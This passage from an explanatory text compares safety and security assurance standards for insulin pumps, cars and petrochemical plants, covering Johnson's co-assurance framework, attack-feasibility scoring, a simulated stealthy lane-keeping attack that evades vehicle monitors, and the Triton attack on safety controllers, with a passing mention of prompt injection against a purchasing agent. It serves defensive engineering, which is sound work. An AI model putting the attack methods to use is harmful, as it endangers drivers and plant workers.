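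The teams would enter this in the log of interaction risks, which the framework uses as context for the joint argument. A useful entry would give the control, the hazard it affects, the chosen solution, the risk they accepted and why, and the person responsible. It should also list changes that would require the teams to review the decision, such as a plan to let a phone stop the pump. The joint argument would then include a claim that a bystander can stop the pump but cannot increase the dose without a code, supported by test results.

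Patching is harder because, as with the nuclear devices, checking an update may take too long given the threat. After a disclosure like the one in 2016, the security team wants to fix every pump immediately, while the safety team wants to verify the changed software first. Johnson notes that updating a certified system is expensive, and that safety engineers don't commonly weigh risks in money.

The links narrow the work. If the patch changes only how the pump pairs with its remote, the teams can start by testing the claims that depend on pairing. Meanwhile, the manufacturer could ask patients to switch off the wireless remote, provided the safety team has checked how patients will manage without it. The log would then record the temporary restriction, the remaining tests and the date by which someone must lift or renew the restriction.

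This goes more smoothly if the teams have written the procedure beforehand. Johnson describes teams that map their exchange points and find they have no procedure for dealing with how some patches affect the safety argument. They can write one, or leave the gap and accept low confidence in the affected claims. In her 2021 slides, Johnson still listed guidance on trade-offs, and when to trigger an exchange, among the open questions.

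### What the evaluation tested

Johnson would have liked to follow the whole framework through real industrial projects over a long period. That was beyond a doctoral project, so she tested parts of it in separate case studies.

Twelve safety and security inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, the people best placed to judge the framework, assessed it at a workshop. Johnson had first compared the regulator's safety principles with its security principles and found that they overlapped on culture, competence and governance, but had little or nothing in common on trade-offs, communication or exchange points. The inspectors' feedback was mostly positive. They warned that the framework depends on its users' communication skills and could add work to small projects, and they suggested simpler models. None of them applied the framework to a real system, and Johnson used their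 judgement as a substitute.

She also added exchange points to existing processes on her own. She found six for EULYNX, a European project to standardise the equipment that controls railway signals and points. The project's head of safety called the analysis informative but said that security people needed to be involved. She found seven for investigations after a cyber incident, but nobody gave feedback on them. Because she did every step herself, the teams never had to negotiate, which is the part most likely to go wrong.

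Another study linked requirements from IEC 61508, a general safety standard, to those in Common Criteria, a general security standard. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (Johnson, Kelly and Gheraibia, 2020) had presented a version of this using a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that connects uncertain events by probabilities. Two independent researchers also tried the linking idea, one on a hospital infusion pump and the other on decoys that lure attackers. Both produced usable links, but Johnson had trained them and they used only a small part of the method. The pump researcher wrote that he had not followed the framework strictly.

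Nobody compared a team using the framework with a team using another method. Johnson hypothesised that the framework makes the joint argument more robust, meaning that it holds up better as threats and evidence change; she did not set out to show that it reduces risk. Part of her evidence is a table in which she herself scored the framework's features against those of seven other approaches. She calls the result a "small claim" and asks for more validation. That seems right to me, because the evidence shows that other people can use some parts of the framework, but not that the whole framework works.

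### From thesis to guidance

One of the two lines of work behind the British guidance that followed began at the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), where members of a functional safety network and a cyber security network agreed that engineers needed shared advice. The resulting code of practice came out on 30 October 2020 with input from the National Cyber Security Centre, which announced it in *Code of Practice for Cyber Security and Safety in Engineering* (2020). The code offers principles for getting safety and security teams to work together. Johnson analysed 611 comments from its final public review, many of which asked for more help with trade-offs and with deciding who is responsible.

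The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) guidance of March 2025 extends the technical principles in that code, uses Johnson's framework to build a joint case, and covers the whole life of a system, from concept to disposal. Adoption by a cross-industry club is a sign that practitioners find the approach plausible, but it doesn't replace the missing trial. The working group also planned advice on mapping safety terms to security terms, but that work was listed as "on hold" in 2025. Teams that follow the framework therefore still have to write the dictionary in step one largely by themselves.

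Government projects had the same difficulty. *Cyber Security Advisory*, which the British government published in November 2025, reports that there had been no model tools or practices for integrating safety and human factors work with "Secure by Design", the policy of building security in from the start. Its recommendations include tracing requirements consistently and passing on any that fall outside a team's scope.

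In the other line of work, the group behind the 2013 device case wrote government-sponsored codes of practice for railways and for cars. Both are mainly for safety engineers who need to know how security affects their existing work. After comments from industry, the group added a route through the documents for security specialists.

The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) publishes the rail code, which has six groups of recommendations on topics including safety policy and culture, security requirements over the system's life, security in operation, incidents, and design. The code is mostly about cyber security but also considers physical and personnel security, because a locked equipment room and a vetted technician can also protect a signalling system. It starts from what a railway organisation should do, whereas Johnson's framework starts from links between the safety and security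 arguments.

The car code is PAS 11281, which BSI first published in 2018 and revised in April 2026. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that BSI can produce faster than a full standard.) The international standard ISO/SAE 21434 followed in 2021. It covers a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, and safety is one of several kinds of damage it considers. PAS 11281 focuses on how security problems can make the system unsafe, and it also covers the connected services and infrastructure around the vehicle. A carmaker could secure its own vehicle well and still depend on a roadside transmitter that somebody else maintains.

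Robert Stroud, a co-author of the 2013 device case, compared the two documents in slides for a working group of the International Federation for Information Processing. The slides are dated June 2026, but their content predates the April revision, so a carmaker should check any difference they describe against the new edition.

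## A lane-keeping attack rated under ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434

Carmakers use ISO 26262 for accidental failures in a vehicle's electronics and ISO/SAE 21434 for attacks on them. Different teams typically apply the two standards, and their results can conflict (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*). Lane keeping, in which a car steers itself to stay between the lane markings, illustrates how the standards fit together, because either a faulty sensor or an attacker can send the car into the next lane.

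### How a hazard gets its integrity level

Under ISO 26262, engineers list the ways a function can fail and the driving situations in which each failure could hurt someone. They rate every combination on three scales:

- Severity, from S0 to S3, is how bad the injuries could be.
- Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how likely the car is to be in that driving situation.
- Controllability runs from C0, where people can generally avoid the harm, to C3, where avoiding it is difficult or impossible.

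The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), the car industry's version of an integrity level, which runs from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). The standard sets out the combinations in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is labelled QM, for quality management, which means the maker's ordinary quality process is enough.

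Suppose lane keeping steers a car towards oncoming traffic on a main road. A head-on crash could kill people, so severity is S3, and cars spend much of their time on such roads, so exposure is E4. If most drivers could grab the wheel in time, controllability is C2, the three ratings add up to 9 and the hazard gets ASIL C. If the steering moves too suddenly for most drivers to react, controllability is C3 and the hazard gets ASIL D.

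The ASIL decides which development processes the maker must follow. Puder, Henle and Sax add in *Threat Assessment and Risk Analysis (TARA) for Interoperable Medical Devices* (2023) that proof of compliance is especially important in car making because parts pass through several layers of suppliers.

Exposure has the same weakness as the boiler's failure rates. Suppose a fault is dangerous only in a rare situation rated E1, such as two-way traffic in a tunnel with one tube closed. With S3 and C3 the total is 7, so the hazard gets only ASIL A, even though an attacker can wait until the car enters the tunnel to trigger the fault.

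### From an asset to a risk value

ISO/SAE 21434 replaces exposure with an estimate of how easily someone could carry out the attack. In its introduction, ISO/SAE (2021) give one aim as helping engineers keep up with "evolving attack methods". Its central procedure is the threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA. Dantas, Nigam and Ruess (2020), in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434*, explain the draft standard through its own example, a headlamp that dips automatically when another car approaches. The steps are:

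1. Define the item, which here is the headlamp system and its surroundings.
2. Identify the assets and the damage scenarios. One asset is the CAN bus, the shared wiring over which a car's control units exchange messages. One damage scenario is the headlamp going out during a night drive.
3. Identify threat scenarios. An attacker could forge the message that controls the lamp.
4. Rate the impact of each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe, separately for safety, money, operation and privacy. The guide rates the lost headlamp "major" for safety and operation and "negligible" for the other two.
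5. Work out the attack paths. One might run from the navigation unit's mobile connection through a gateway to the headlamp's bus.
6. Rate the attack feasibility of each path from very low to high. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard suggests using the easiest.
7. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
8. Decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

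The standard gives an example matrix for step 7, but a carmaker may use a different one. In the example, as feasibility goes from very low to high, the risk value rises from 2 to 5 for a severe impact and from 1 to 4 for a major impact. It stays at 1 for a negligible impact.

### Where the two standards meet

The safety and security teams exchange results mainly at step 4. Safety impact ratings have to come from ISO 26262, so the safety team's judgement of how badly a lane departure could hurt people becomes an input to the security team's risk value. The security team should also pass results to the safety team. Authenticating every message on the bus would make a forged lane position much harder to send, but it uses bandwidth and computing time, so the safety team has to check whether the steering still reacts fast enough.

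Li and colleagues merge the two assessments to avoid this back-and-forth. They add controllability to the security rating and convert the combined risk into an ASIL and a security risk level. In their case study, an attacker makes an experimental car brake when nothing is in the way. They score the effort needed to attack through the car's Wi-Fi at 15 points, which makes this path moderately feasible. Combined with a severity of 2 and a controllability of 3, that rating gives ASIL C.

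This makes the ASIL depend on how hard the attack is. If a leak lowered the inside knowledge an attacker needs by one step on their scale, the score would fall from 15 to 11 and their table would give ASIL D. The brakes' developers would then face a stricter integrity level although nothing in the car had changed. Johnson and Kelly's objection to a single combined score seems to apply here, and keeping the two ratings separate while sharing severity between them avoids the problem.

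The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe published UN Regulation 155 in 2021. Where it applies, a carmaker can't get type approval, the official permission to sell a model, without a security risk assessment of the vehicle and a cybersecurity management system that covers development, production and the years after production. Li and colleagues say the regulation points to ISO/SAE 21434 as the general framework for managing these risks.

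The regulation also lists threats that the carmaker must consider. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) points to three of them: extraction of cryptographic keys, debug ports left over from development, and manipulation of the electronics. All three usually involve someone handling the hardware, so the carmaker can't ignore an attack just because it needs physical access.

### Scoring the attacker's effort

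ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't prescribe how to rate feasibility. Its Annex G offers three example approaches, and the most detailed one uses attack potential, a score for the effort an attack needs. The team picks a level for each of five factors and adds the points:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day: 0; up to 1 week: 1; up to 1 month: 4; up to 6 months: 17; more than 6 months: 19 |
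| Specialist expertise | layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |
| **Attack feasibility by total** | 0–13: high; 14–19: medium; 20–24: low; 25 or more: very low |

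The scale is easy to read backwards. A high score means that the attack takes a lot of effort, so its feasibility is low.

Elapsed time includes finding a weakness as well as developing and using an attack. It has the largest single jump, from 4 points for up to one month to 17 for up to six months. If a team can't decide between one month and two, its possible scores therefore differ by 13 points, which is more than the width of the medium and low bands combined.

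### An attack on lane keeping

*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, by ud din and Ahmed (2026), uses this table to rate a simulated attack. In the simulation, a sensor measures the car's distance from the lane centre and sends it over the CAN bus a thousand times a second. A Kalman filter predicts each value from a model of the car and corrects the prediction slightly when the measurement arrives. The controller steers using the filter's estimate.

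A monitor compares the filter's prediction with the measurement and raises an alarm when the gap is large. A sudden jump in the measurement triggers the alarm, but a false value that drifts slowly does not, because the filter adjusts its estimate to follow the drift and the gap stays small.

The attacker sits between the sensor and the lane-keeping controller and can change only this one signal. She first records ordinary driving, then uses the recording to fit a formula that predicts the next distance from the previous 40 distances, past steering commands and the car's turning rate. She also measures how far the formula is usually off to estimate how large an error looks normal. Her estimate was within 1% of the true limit.

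During the attack, she sends the formula's prediction plus a small error, which she gradually increases to eight times the limit, or about 1.1 m. The filter accepts these values, and the controller steers the car to correct a drift that hasn't happened. The distance reported on the bus still looks like a normal lane change.

The researchers compared her with an attacker who uses the same trick but has the car's design data, including the vehicle model and the filter's settings. They also tried five cruder attacks: blocking the signal, sending random values, replaying old ones, freezing the signal and adding random noise. They trained the attacker's formula and the detectors on a weave and a double lane change, then tested the attacks during a single lane change, which was not used in training. The attack started 2.4 seconds into each 12-second run, and the results are averages over three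 runs.

The attacker without design data moved the car 1.25 m from its intended path (1.27 m in one of the paper's tables). The limit was 0.9 m, half the lane's width. The car was outside the lane for 9.21 of the remaining 9.6 seconds. The attacker with design data did no better, at 1.25 m and 9.20 seconds.

Seven monitors checked for the attacks. Five were machine-learning systems that look for unusual bus traffic, one was the gap monitor described above, and one checked only that messages kept arriving. The researchers set each to raise false alarms on at most about 1% of normal samples. No monitor's alarm rate exceeded 2.4% during the attack that used no design data. The best monitor's alarm rate was between 66% and 100% on four of the five cruder attacks. It was only 32% on the fifth, random noise, but the noise never pushed the car out of its lane.

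A monitor that counted alarms over several seconds might notice the attack even at an alarm rate of 2.4%. At a thousand samples a second, that rate produces about 230 alarms in 9.6 seconds, compared with about 96 at a 1% false-alarm rate. The researchers judged each monitor by its average alarm rate and counted anything up to 3% as undetected.

The simulated vehicle is also very different from a family car. It weighs 380 kg and travels at 20 km/h, and the control loop has no driver who could take over. The model is linear, so it becomes unrealistic when the car turns far from its path. In the frozen-signal attack, it gives a sideways displacement of 64 m in 9.6 seconds, although a car at 20 km/h covers only about 53 m in that time. The 1.25 m result is more believable because it involves much smaller movements. It is good evidence that an attacker can evade these monitors without design data,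 but weak evidence of how severe the injuries in a real crash would be.

### Where the 8 and the 21 come from

The researchers scored the two attackers as follows:

| Factor | Without design data | With design data |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 week: 1 | up to 1 month: 4 |
| Specialist expertise | proficient: 3 | expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | public: 0 | confidential: 7 |
| Window of opportunity | moderate: 4 | moderate: 4 |
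| Equipment | standard: 0 | standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **8, high feasibility** | **21, low feasibility** |

Both attackers cause a severe impact, and the example matrix gives a risk value of 5 for the attacker without design data and 3 for the attacker with it. A carmaker that considered only the well-informed attacker would underestimate the risk. Much of the earlier theory of stealthy attacks was based on such an attacker.

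Knowledge accounts for only 7 points of the 13-point difference. The other 6 come from the researchers' judgement that the informed attacker also needs more time and skill. If only the knowledge score changed, the total would fall from 21 to 14, which is medium rather than high.

The low score also depends on the assumption that the attacker has already reached the bus. The researchers give her a week at most because she only has to fit a formula, not discover a vulnerability. Someone attacking from the internet would first have to break into a connected part of the car, which could take more time and expertise. The 15 points that Li and colleagues gave their Wi-Fi attack include that step.

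### Why the risk value ignores alarms

The risk value combines impact with feasibility, and none of the five feasibility factors covers whether the car would notice the attack. The study therefore gives the same value to attacks that the monitors catch and attacks that they miss:

| Attack | Score | Highest alarm rate | Largest displacement | Risk value | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
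| Stealthy, without design data | 8 | 2.4% | 1.25 m | 5 | 4.91 |
| Stealthy, with design data | 21 | 2.2% | 1.25 m | 3 | 2.96 |
| Blocked signal | 1 | 100% | 1.02 m | 5 | 1.00 |
| Random values | 1 | 99.9% | 24.88 m | 5 | 1.01 |
| Replayed values | 8 | 79.2% | 23.17 m | 5 | 1.83 |
| Frozen signal | 1 | 66.2% | 63.95 m | 5 | 2.35 |
| Random noise | 1 | 32.4% | 0.16 m | 1 | 1.00 |

The last column is the researchers' own proposal. ISO/SAE 21434 gives an example formula in which the risk value is 1 plus the product of an impact number and a feasibility number. For a severe impact with high feasibility, the product is 4. The researchers multiply this product by the share of attacked samples that the best monitor misses. With the frozen signal, that share is about 34%, so the adjusted risk value is 1 + 4 × 0.34, or roughly 2.35.

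This separates the attacks, but it treats an alarm as if it kept the car in its lane. The random values pushed the simulated car far off the road while the monitors raised alarms almost constantly, yet the adjusted value is still close to the minimum. An alarm reduces the risk only if it leads to a response in time, such as the system switching to another sensor or the driver taking over. A more useful measure would compare the time to the first effective response with the time until the car crosses the line.

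A carmaker can also account for detection within the standard by writing the threat scenario as "an attacker moves the car out of its lane before the system responds" and including only the attack paths that achieve this. If the response to alarms is fast enough, this excludes the crude attacks and leaves the stealthy one, with its high feasibility and a risk value of 5. The team would have to show that the response works, which it should do anyway.

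### One fault, four ratings

Breier and Hou examined how the three approaches in Annex G treat attacks on a car's hardware. They focused on an attacker who has physical access to a control unit and measures its power use, disturbs its processor, or connects to a debug port that the manufacturer left open.

The simplest approach rates feasibility only by where the attack comes from. Feasibility is high for an attack over a network, medium for one from an adjacent network, low for one that needs local access, and very low for one that needs physical access. Every physical attack gets the same rating, however well or badly the maker protected the part.

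Another approach borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale for software flaws. It multiplies 8.22 by four numbers for the attack's route, its complexity, the privileges it needs, and whether a user has to do something. Physical access sets the route to 0.20. Even if the other three numbers are as high as possible, the result is

8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.91.

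Scores up to 1.05 count as very low, so this approach also gives every physical attack the lowest rating. Extracting a key shared by a whole fleet through an exposed debug port gets the same rating as extracting a key from a well-tested security chip.

The attack-potential approach can tell those two apart, but its result depends heavily on who the team imagines attacking. Breier and Hou's clearest example is fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip at the right instant so that it makes a mistake. Here an electromagnetic pulse makes the chip skip its check that new software is genuine. They assume that the chip has no special protection against this. The factors appear in the same order as in the Annex G table:

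| Attacker | Points | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to develop the attack, with unlimited access to a unit | 17 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 | 27 | very low |
| Follower who owns the car or a spare unit | 1 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 | 11 | high |
| Follower working in a repair shop | 1 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 4 | 15 | medium |
| Follower with brief access to someone else's car | 1 + 6 + 0 + 10 + 4 | 21 | low |

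The chip is the same in every row. If the impact is major, the risk value ranges from 1 to 4 depending on which attacker the team has in mind. Publishing the method makes the biggest difference, because it cuts the elapsed time from months to a week. (The same could happen to the purchasing agent once someone posts a working prompt injection.)

The lane-keeping attack's rating is just as sensitive to assumptions about the attacker. Its moderate window of opportunity fits Breier and Hou's repair-shop attacker. For a stranger who has to tamper with someone else's car unnoticed, they would use the "difficult" level, which raises the score from 8 to 14 and lowers the feasibility to medium. If the stranger has to connect a device to the car's wiring, the simplest rating approach gives the attack very low feasibility and reduces the risk value from 5 to 2. A remote attack would get high feasibility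 and a risk value of 5. A reader who sees only the final number can't tell which of these attackers the team considered.

Breier and Hou cite tests in which processors certified to ASIL D were still susceptible to fault injection. Those processors use lockstep, in which two cores run the same program and compare results. Lockstep is a good defence against a random fault in one core, but an attacker can also inject faults that aren't random.

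To fix this, they require evidence before a rating can assume that hardware resists attack. They sort the attack steps into three groups. For low-risk steps, a written argument is enough. For more serious steps, the supplier must provide a summary of an evaluation. The carmaker needs detailed test results on production-like hardware if a successful step would affect many cars or defeat a key protection, or if someone has already published a similar attack. Until the evidence arrives, the team rates the step as though a later attacker could copy a known method.

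One invented example is a gateway that stores the keys for authenticating safety messages. An attacker might recover the keys by measuring the chip's power use. The attack scores 27 and has a risk value of 2 if the supplier provides a relevant evaluation, but scores 8 and has a risk value of 5 if it doesn't. The supplier's statement that the chip contains countermeasures would not be enough to change the score of 8.

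They also recommend looking for easier attack routes first. If an open debug port reveals the same key, the team should close the port before paying for a power-measurement test. They reviewed ten published attacks on car components, and seven used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism. They chose the ten themselves, and all ten succeeded, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often the method would lead to unnecessary tests. They also haven't measured whether different teams using the method would reach the same ratings. Still, the method requires the team to state which attacker it has in mind and what evidence it has, and the arithmetic above suggests that these matter more than the choice of matrix.

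### Security levels that resemble ASILs

ISO/SAE 21434 also has cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs), which set how rigorous a team's security work should be. Annex E describes four, from CAL1 to CAL4, and gives an example that assigns them by impact and attack route. In that example, physical attacks with a moderate or major impact get CAL1, and those with a severe impact get CAL2. The lane-keeping function could therefore need ASIL D for accidental failures but only CAL2 for an attacker who connects to its wiring.

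The levels can differ without either being wrong, because they rate different things. But a reader could take a high ASIL as a sign of good security, or a low CAL as proof that a physical attack is hard. Breier and Hou avoid the second misreading by allowing a single attack step to require hardware tests even when the overall CAL is low.

A supplementary document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, is meant to develop the levels further. GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) describes a 2025 draft that reduced them from four to three (Basic, Intermediate and Advanced). The level determines which activities a team performs, how deeply and formally it performs them, and how independent the people who check the work must be.

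The draft also introduced targeted attack feasibility, the rating that a designer expects a part to reach once its security controls are in place. The 2025 draft put the idea in an annex for information only. A carmaker could, for example, ask a supplier to keep the feasibility of forging lane positions "low". The carmaker would also need to name the attacker, because the fault-injection example is rated "low" for a stranger and "high" for an owner.

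The document has taken longer than planned. In *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (December 2025), Wooderson reported that it was about to go to a ballot and expected publication in early 2026. The German standards body DIN still listed it as a draft in an edition dated July 2026 (*ISO/SAE DPAS 8475*, 2026), and Breier and Hou describe it as "under publication". Until the final text is out, a supplier contract should state which version of the levels it uses, since level 2 on a four-level scale may not require the same work as level 2 on a three-level scale.

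### The cybersecurity case

Because a risk value doesn't show why the remaining risk is acceptable, ISO/SAE 21434 also requires a security assurance case, which it calls the cybersecurity case. Dantas and colleagues describe it as the high-level argument for the degree of cybersecurity a project has achieved.

For lane keeping, one claim might be that an attacker who can change the lane-position signal cannot move the car more than 0.9 m off its path before the system responds. The evidence could include tests of message authentication and measurements of how quickly the system reacts to an alarm. The tests of the monitors should include the slow, stealthy attack, because catching random values 99.9% of the time is little evidence that the monitors would catch an attacker who avoids sudden changes. The safety case should also specify the attacker and the assumptions behind each score, including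 how the attacker got onto the bus.

Keeping such a case up to date takes a lot of work. Dantas and colleagues propose writing the argument in formal logic so that software can check it. An engineer could use the software to find which listed threats still lack a countermeasure, or to check whether a new countermeasure adds a delay that breaks a safety assumption. After an update, the software would recheck only the affected parts. They illustrate the approach with the headlamp and leave several research problems open. The results depend on the threats and delays that people have entered, so the software would not have revealed the stealthy lane-keeping attack to a team that had considered only attackers with design data.

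ISO 26262 requires a separate safety case, and the safety and cybersecurity cases need a shared claim if they are to support each other. That claim could be about the lane-position signal. The safety case might assume that the signal is accurate to within a certain distance, and the cybersecurity case would have to show that this holds against a named attacker. If someone publishes an easier attack, the safety team can see which of its claims to recheck, as in Johnson's insulin-pump example. The British code PAS 11281 is probably the more direct guide to writing the shared claim because it focuses on safety.

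## The Triton attack and the pairing of IEC 61508 with IEC 62443

The lane-keeping attack was simulated, but in 2017 attackers broke into the safety controllers of a working petrochemical plant with malware that researchers named Triton (also Trisis or HatMan). Plants like this one use two families of standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508 addresses failures of safety equipment, and IEC 62443 addresses attacks on control systems.

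### What the controllers were for

A petrochemical plant usually has two sets of computers. The control system runs the process by opening valves and adjusting temperatures, and the safety instrumented system shuts the process down if it becomes dangerous. They correspond to the burner control and the cut-outs in the boiler example.

The plant's safety controllers were Triconex units made by Schneider Electric. Rhysider, host of the podcast *Darknet Diaries*, interviewed two of the investigators and reported that the affected controllers protected the burners and the sulphur recovery unit. That unit handles hydrogen sulphide, a gas that can kill almost instantly.

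Hart Energy's *Russian Agents Charged Targeting US Nuclear Plant, Saudi Oil Refinery* mentions earlier reports that the site of the Triton attack was Petro Rabigh, on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. In *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, a report for the US research organisation MITRE, Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) accept that the site was Saudi but say nobody has confidently identified the company.

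### Two shutdowns

In June 2017 one controller failed and the plant shut down. The manufacturer's staff examined the controller and found nothing wrong with it, and the plant restarted. On the evening of Friday 4 August, six controllers failed at once and the plant shut down again. This time the logs showed that someone had sent changes to the controllers, although nobody had approved any for that evening.

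As a safeguard, a Triconex controller accepts a new program only while its physical key is in the programming position. According to Rhysider, staff had left the keys of all six controllers in that position, perhaps to save a ten-minute walk, and operators cleared the resulting alerts every day.

The attackers had moved from the company's office network to the plant's network and then to the safety system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). Bugs in their malware caused several controllers to detect an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state. Schneider Electric's Andrew Kling said in Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* (2018) that the malware would probably have gone unnoticed if the plant had not shut down.

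The plant was slow to recognise the attack. Its staff investigated for weeks, and when they asked Julian Gutmanis, a specialist in industrial incidents, to join a call, they described the problem as mechanical. Jeffries and colleagues say that the plant's usual support for the safety system didn't identify a cyber-attack at first, and that the plant consulted security specialists only after repeated failures.

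By the time Gutmanis and his colleague Naser Aldossary arrived, managers had restarted the plant because a shutdown was so expensive. Aldossary told Rhysider that he walked outside and wondered whether he should be breathing the air. WaterISAC, an information-sharing body for water companies, quotes Gutmanis as saying, "We knew that we couldn't rely on the integrity of the safety systems."

The attackers were still active. Someone deleted the attackers' tools from a plant computer while investigators were working there, and the FBI says they later got back into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

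In Johnson's terms, the June failure was a missed exchange point. The safety engineers could find no reason for the controller's failure, and they had no rule requiring them to report unexplained failures to the security team. Such a rule would have taken the plant very little effort and might have exposed the attackers two months earlier.

### Who did it

The U.S. Department of the Treasury says in *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin’s War* (2022) that TsNIIKhM, a Russian state research institute, built the Triton malware. The Treasury sanctioned the institute in October 2020, then sanctioned two of its leaders and an employee, Evgeny Gladkikh, in March 2022.

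Prosecutors have charged Gladkikh with conspiring and attempting to damage an energy facility. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises the indictment, which alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to make the safety system behave unsafely while appearing to work normally. They also allegedly tried and failed to break into an American company that owned similar refineries. Gladkikh is presumed innocent unless convicted.

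The attribution affects the choice of design-basis threat. The security firm Mandiant reported that the attackers were in the company's network for at least a year before they reached the safety system, as Jeffries and colleagues note. A test team's failure to reach the controllers in six weeks would therefore be weak evidence that attackers like these could not reach them.

### Safety integrity levels

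IEC (2022) defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, and ISO 26262, the car standard with the ASILs, derives from it. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004) explains that engineers need to specify what each safety function must do and how reliably it must do it. This required reliability is the function's safety integrity level (SIL).

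The levels run from 1 to 4, and each has a band of failure probabilities. A function that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown, has a limit on the probability that it fails when needed. A function that acts often or continuously has a limit on dangerous failures per hour. PR electronics, which makes instruments for industrial plants, gives the bands as follows:

| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
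|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

Each band includes its lower limit but not its upper one. A shutdown function that fails one time in 1,000 is therefore SIL 2 and just misses SIL 3, while one that fails one time in ten doesn't qualify for any level.

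The failure probability alone isn't enough to achieve a SIL. ABB's *SIL Methodology Brochure* also lists limits on the hardware's architecture, such as how many faults it must tolerate, and "systematic capability", which concerns how well the makers avoided design mistakes. The standard uses systematic capability to address software, which doesn't wear out.

None of these requirements measures resistance to attack. Rhysider plays an advertisement claiming that Triconex systems had run for more than 600 million hours without failing when needed. That record may be good evidence about random faults, but it is almost no evidence about what happens when someone loads a new program into the controller. The controllers were also triple-redundant, which helps when one of the three channels develops a fault but not when an attacker changes the program that all three run.

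### Security levels

IEC 62443 grades protection by the attacker it should withstand. Its four security levels (SLs) work like a ready-made set of design-basis threats:

| Level | What the protection should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| SL 2 | Deliberate attack by simple means, with few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| SL 3 | Deliberate attack by sophisticated means, with moderate resources, knowledge of industrial control systems and moderate motivation |
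| SL 4 | As SL 3, but with extensive resources and high motivation |

Engineers divide a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment that need the same protection, and set a level for each zone rather than one for the whole plant. They also identify the conduits, which are the communication links between zones. The office computers might form one zone, the control system another and the safety controllers a third. The standard expects safety equipment to have a separate zone. If the engineers can't separate it from the equipment around it, they have to treat the combined zone as safety-related.

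Each zone has three kinds of security level. The target level is what the owner decides, after a risk assessment, that the zone needs. The capability level is what a product or system can provide if its users configure it correctly. The achieved level is what the zone provides in practice. The standard also divides security into seven areas, including user authentication, system integrity and restricted data flow, so a zone may achieve SL 3 in one area and only SL 1 in another.

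The plant's controllers show how the last two differ. A key in the normal running position would have blocked the attackers' changes, at least by the route they used, so this protection counted towards the controller's capability. The plant got no benefit from it because the key was in the programming position. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, a US government advisory, describes a later version of the controller as compliant with IEC 62443. That compliance concerns what the product can do, and a plant that installs it as a replacement still has to lock the cabinet and turn the key to the running position.

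Gary Williams of Schneider Electric said that the breach wouldn't have happened if the plant had followed its controller manuals and IEC 62443, according to Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*. The keys, the unlocked cabinets and a safety system reachable from the office side of the network support his claim. But his company made the controllers, and the FBI later described a vulnerability in them that Schneider Electric had to fix. Attackers with a year to work might also have found another way in. It is safer to conclude that following the standard would have made the attack much harder.

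### Why the scales don't convert

A SIL 3 function does not necessarily need SL 3 protection, although both scales have four levels. A SIL limits how often one safety function may fail, while an SL describes the attacker a zone or product is meant to withstand. A limit such as "fails less than once in 1,000 demands" cannot be converted into "withstands an attacker with moderate resources" because it contains no information about attackers.

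In one hypothetical plant, a SIL 3 shutdown function is built from hard-wired relays in a locked room, with no network connection. In another, a SIL 1 function runs in a controller that engineers reach over the internet. The second function needs less reliability but probably much more protection against remote attackers.

Both assessments use the severity of the accident. A possible release of hydrogen sulphide, for example, is a reason for both a high SIL and a high target SL. The safety team also needs to know how often the process goes wrong, and the security team needs to know who might attack and by what route. As with cars, the teams can share the severity assessment and keep their ratings separate.

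### When three layers become one

Plant engineers often decide how good a safety function must be by listing the layers of protection and multiplying their probabilities of failure. IEC includes this method, called layer of protection analysis, in an annex to IEC 61508. Suppose pressure rises in a reactor and three layers can stop it:

- The control system corrects the pressure automatically, but fails one time in ten.
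- An operator responds to an alarm, but fails one time in ten.
- The safety controller shuts the process down, but fails one time in 1,000.

If the layers fail independently, the probability that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. If the pressure rises dangerously once in ten years, an accident happens about once in a million years.

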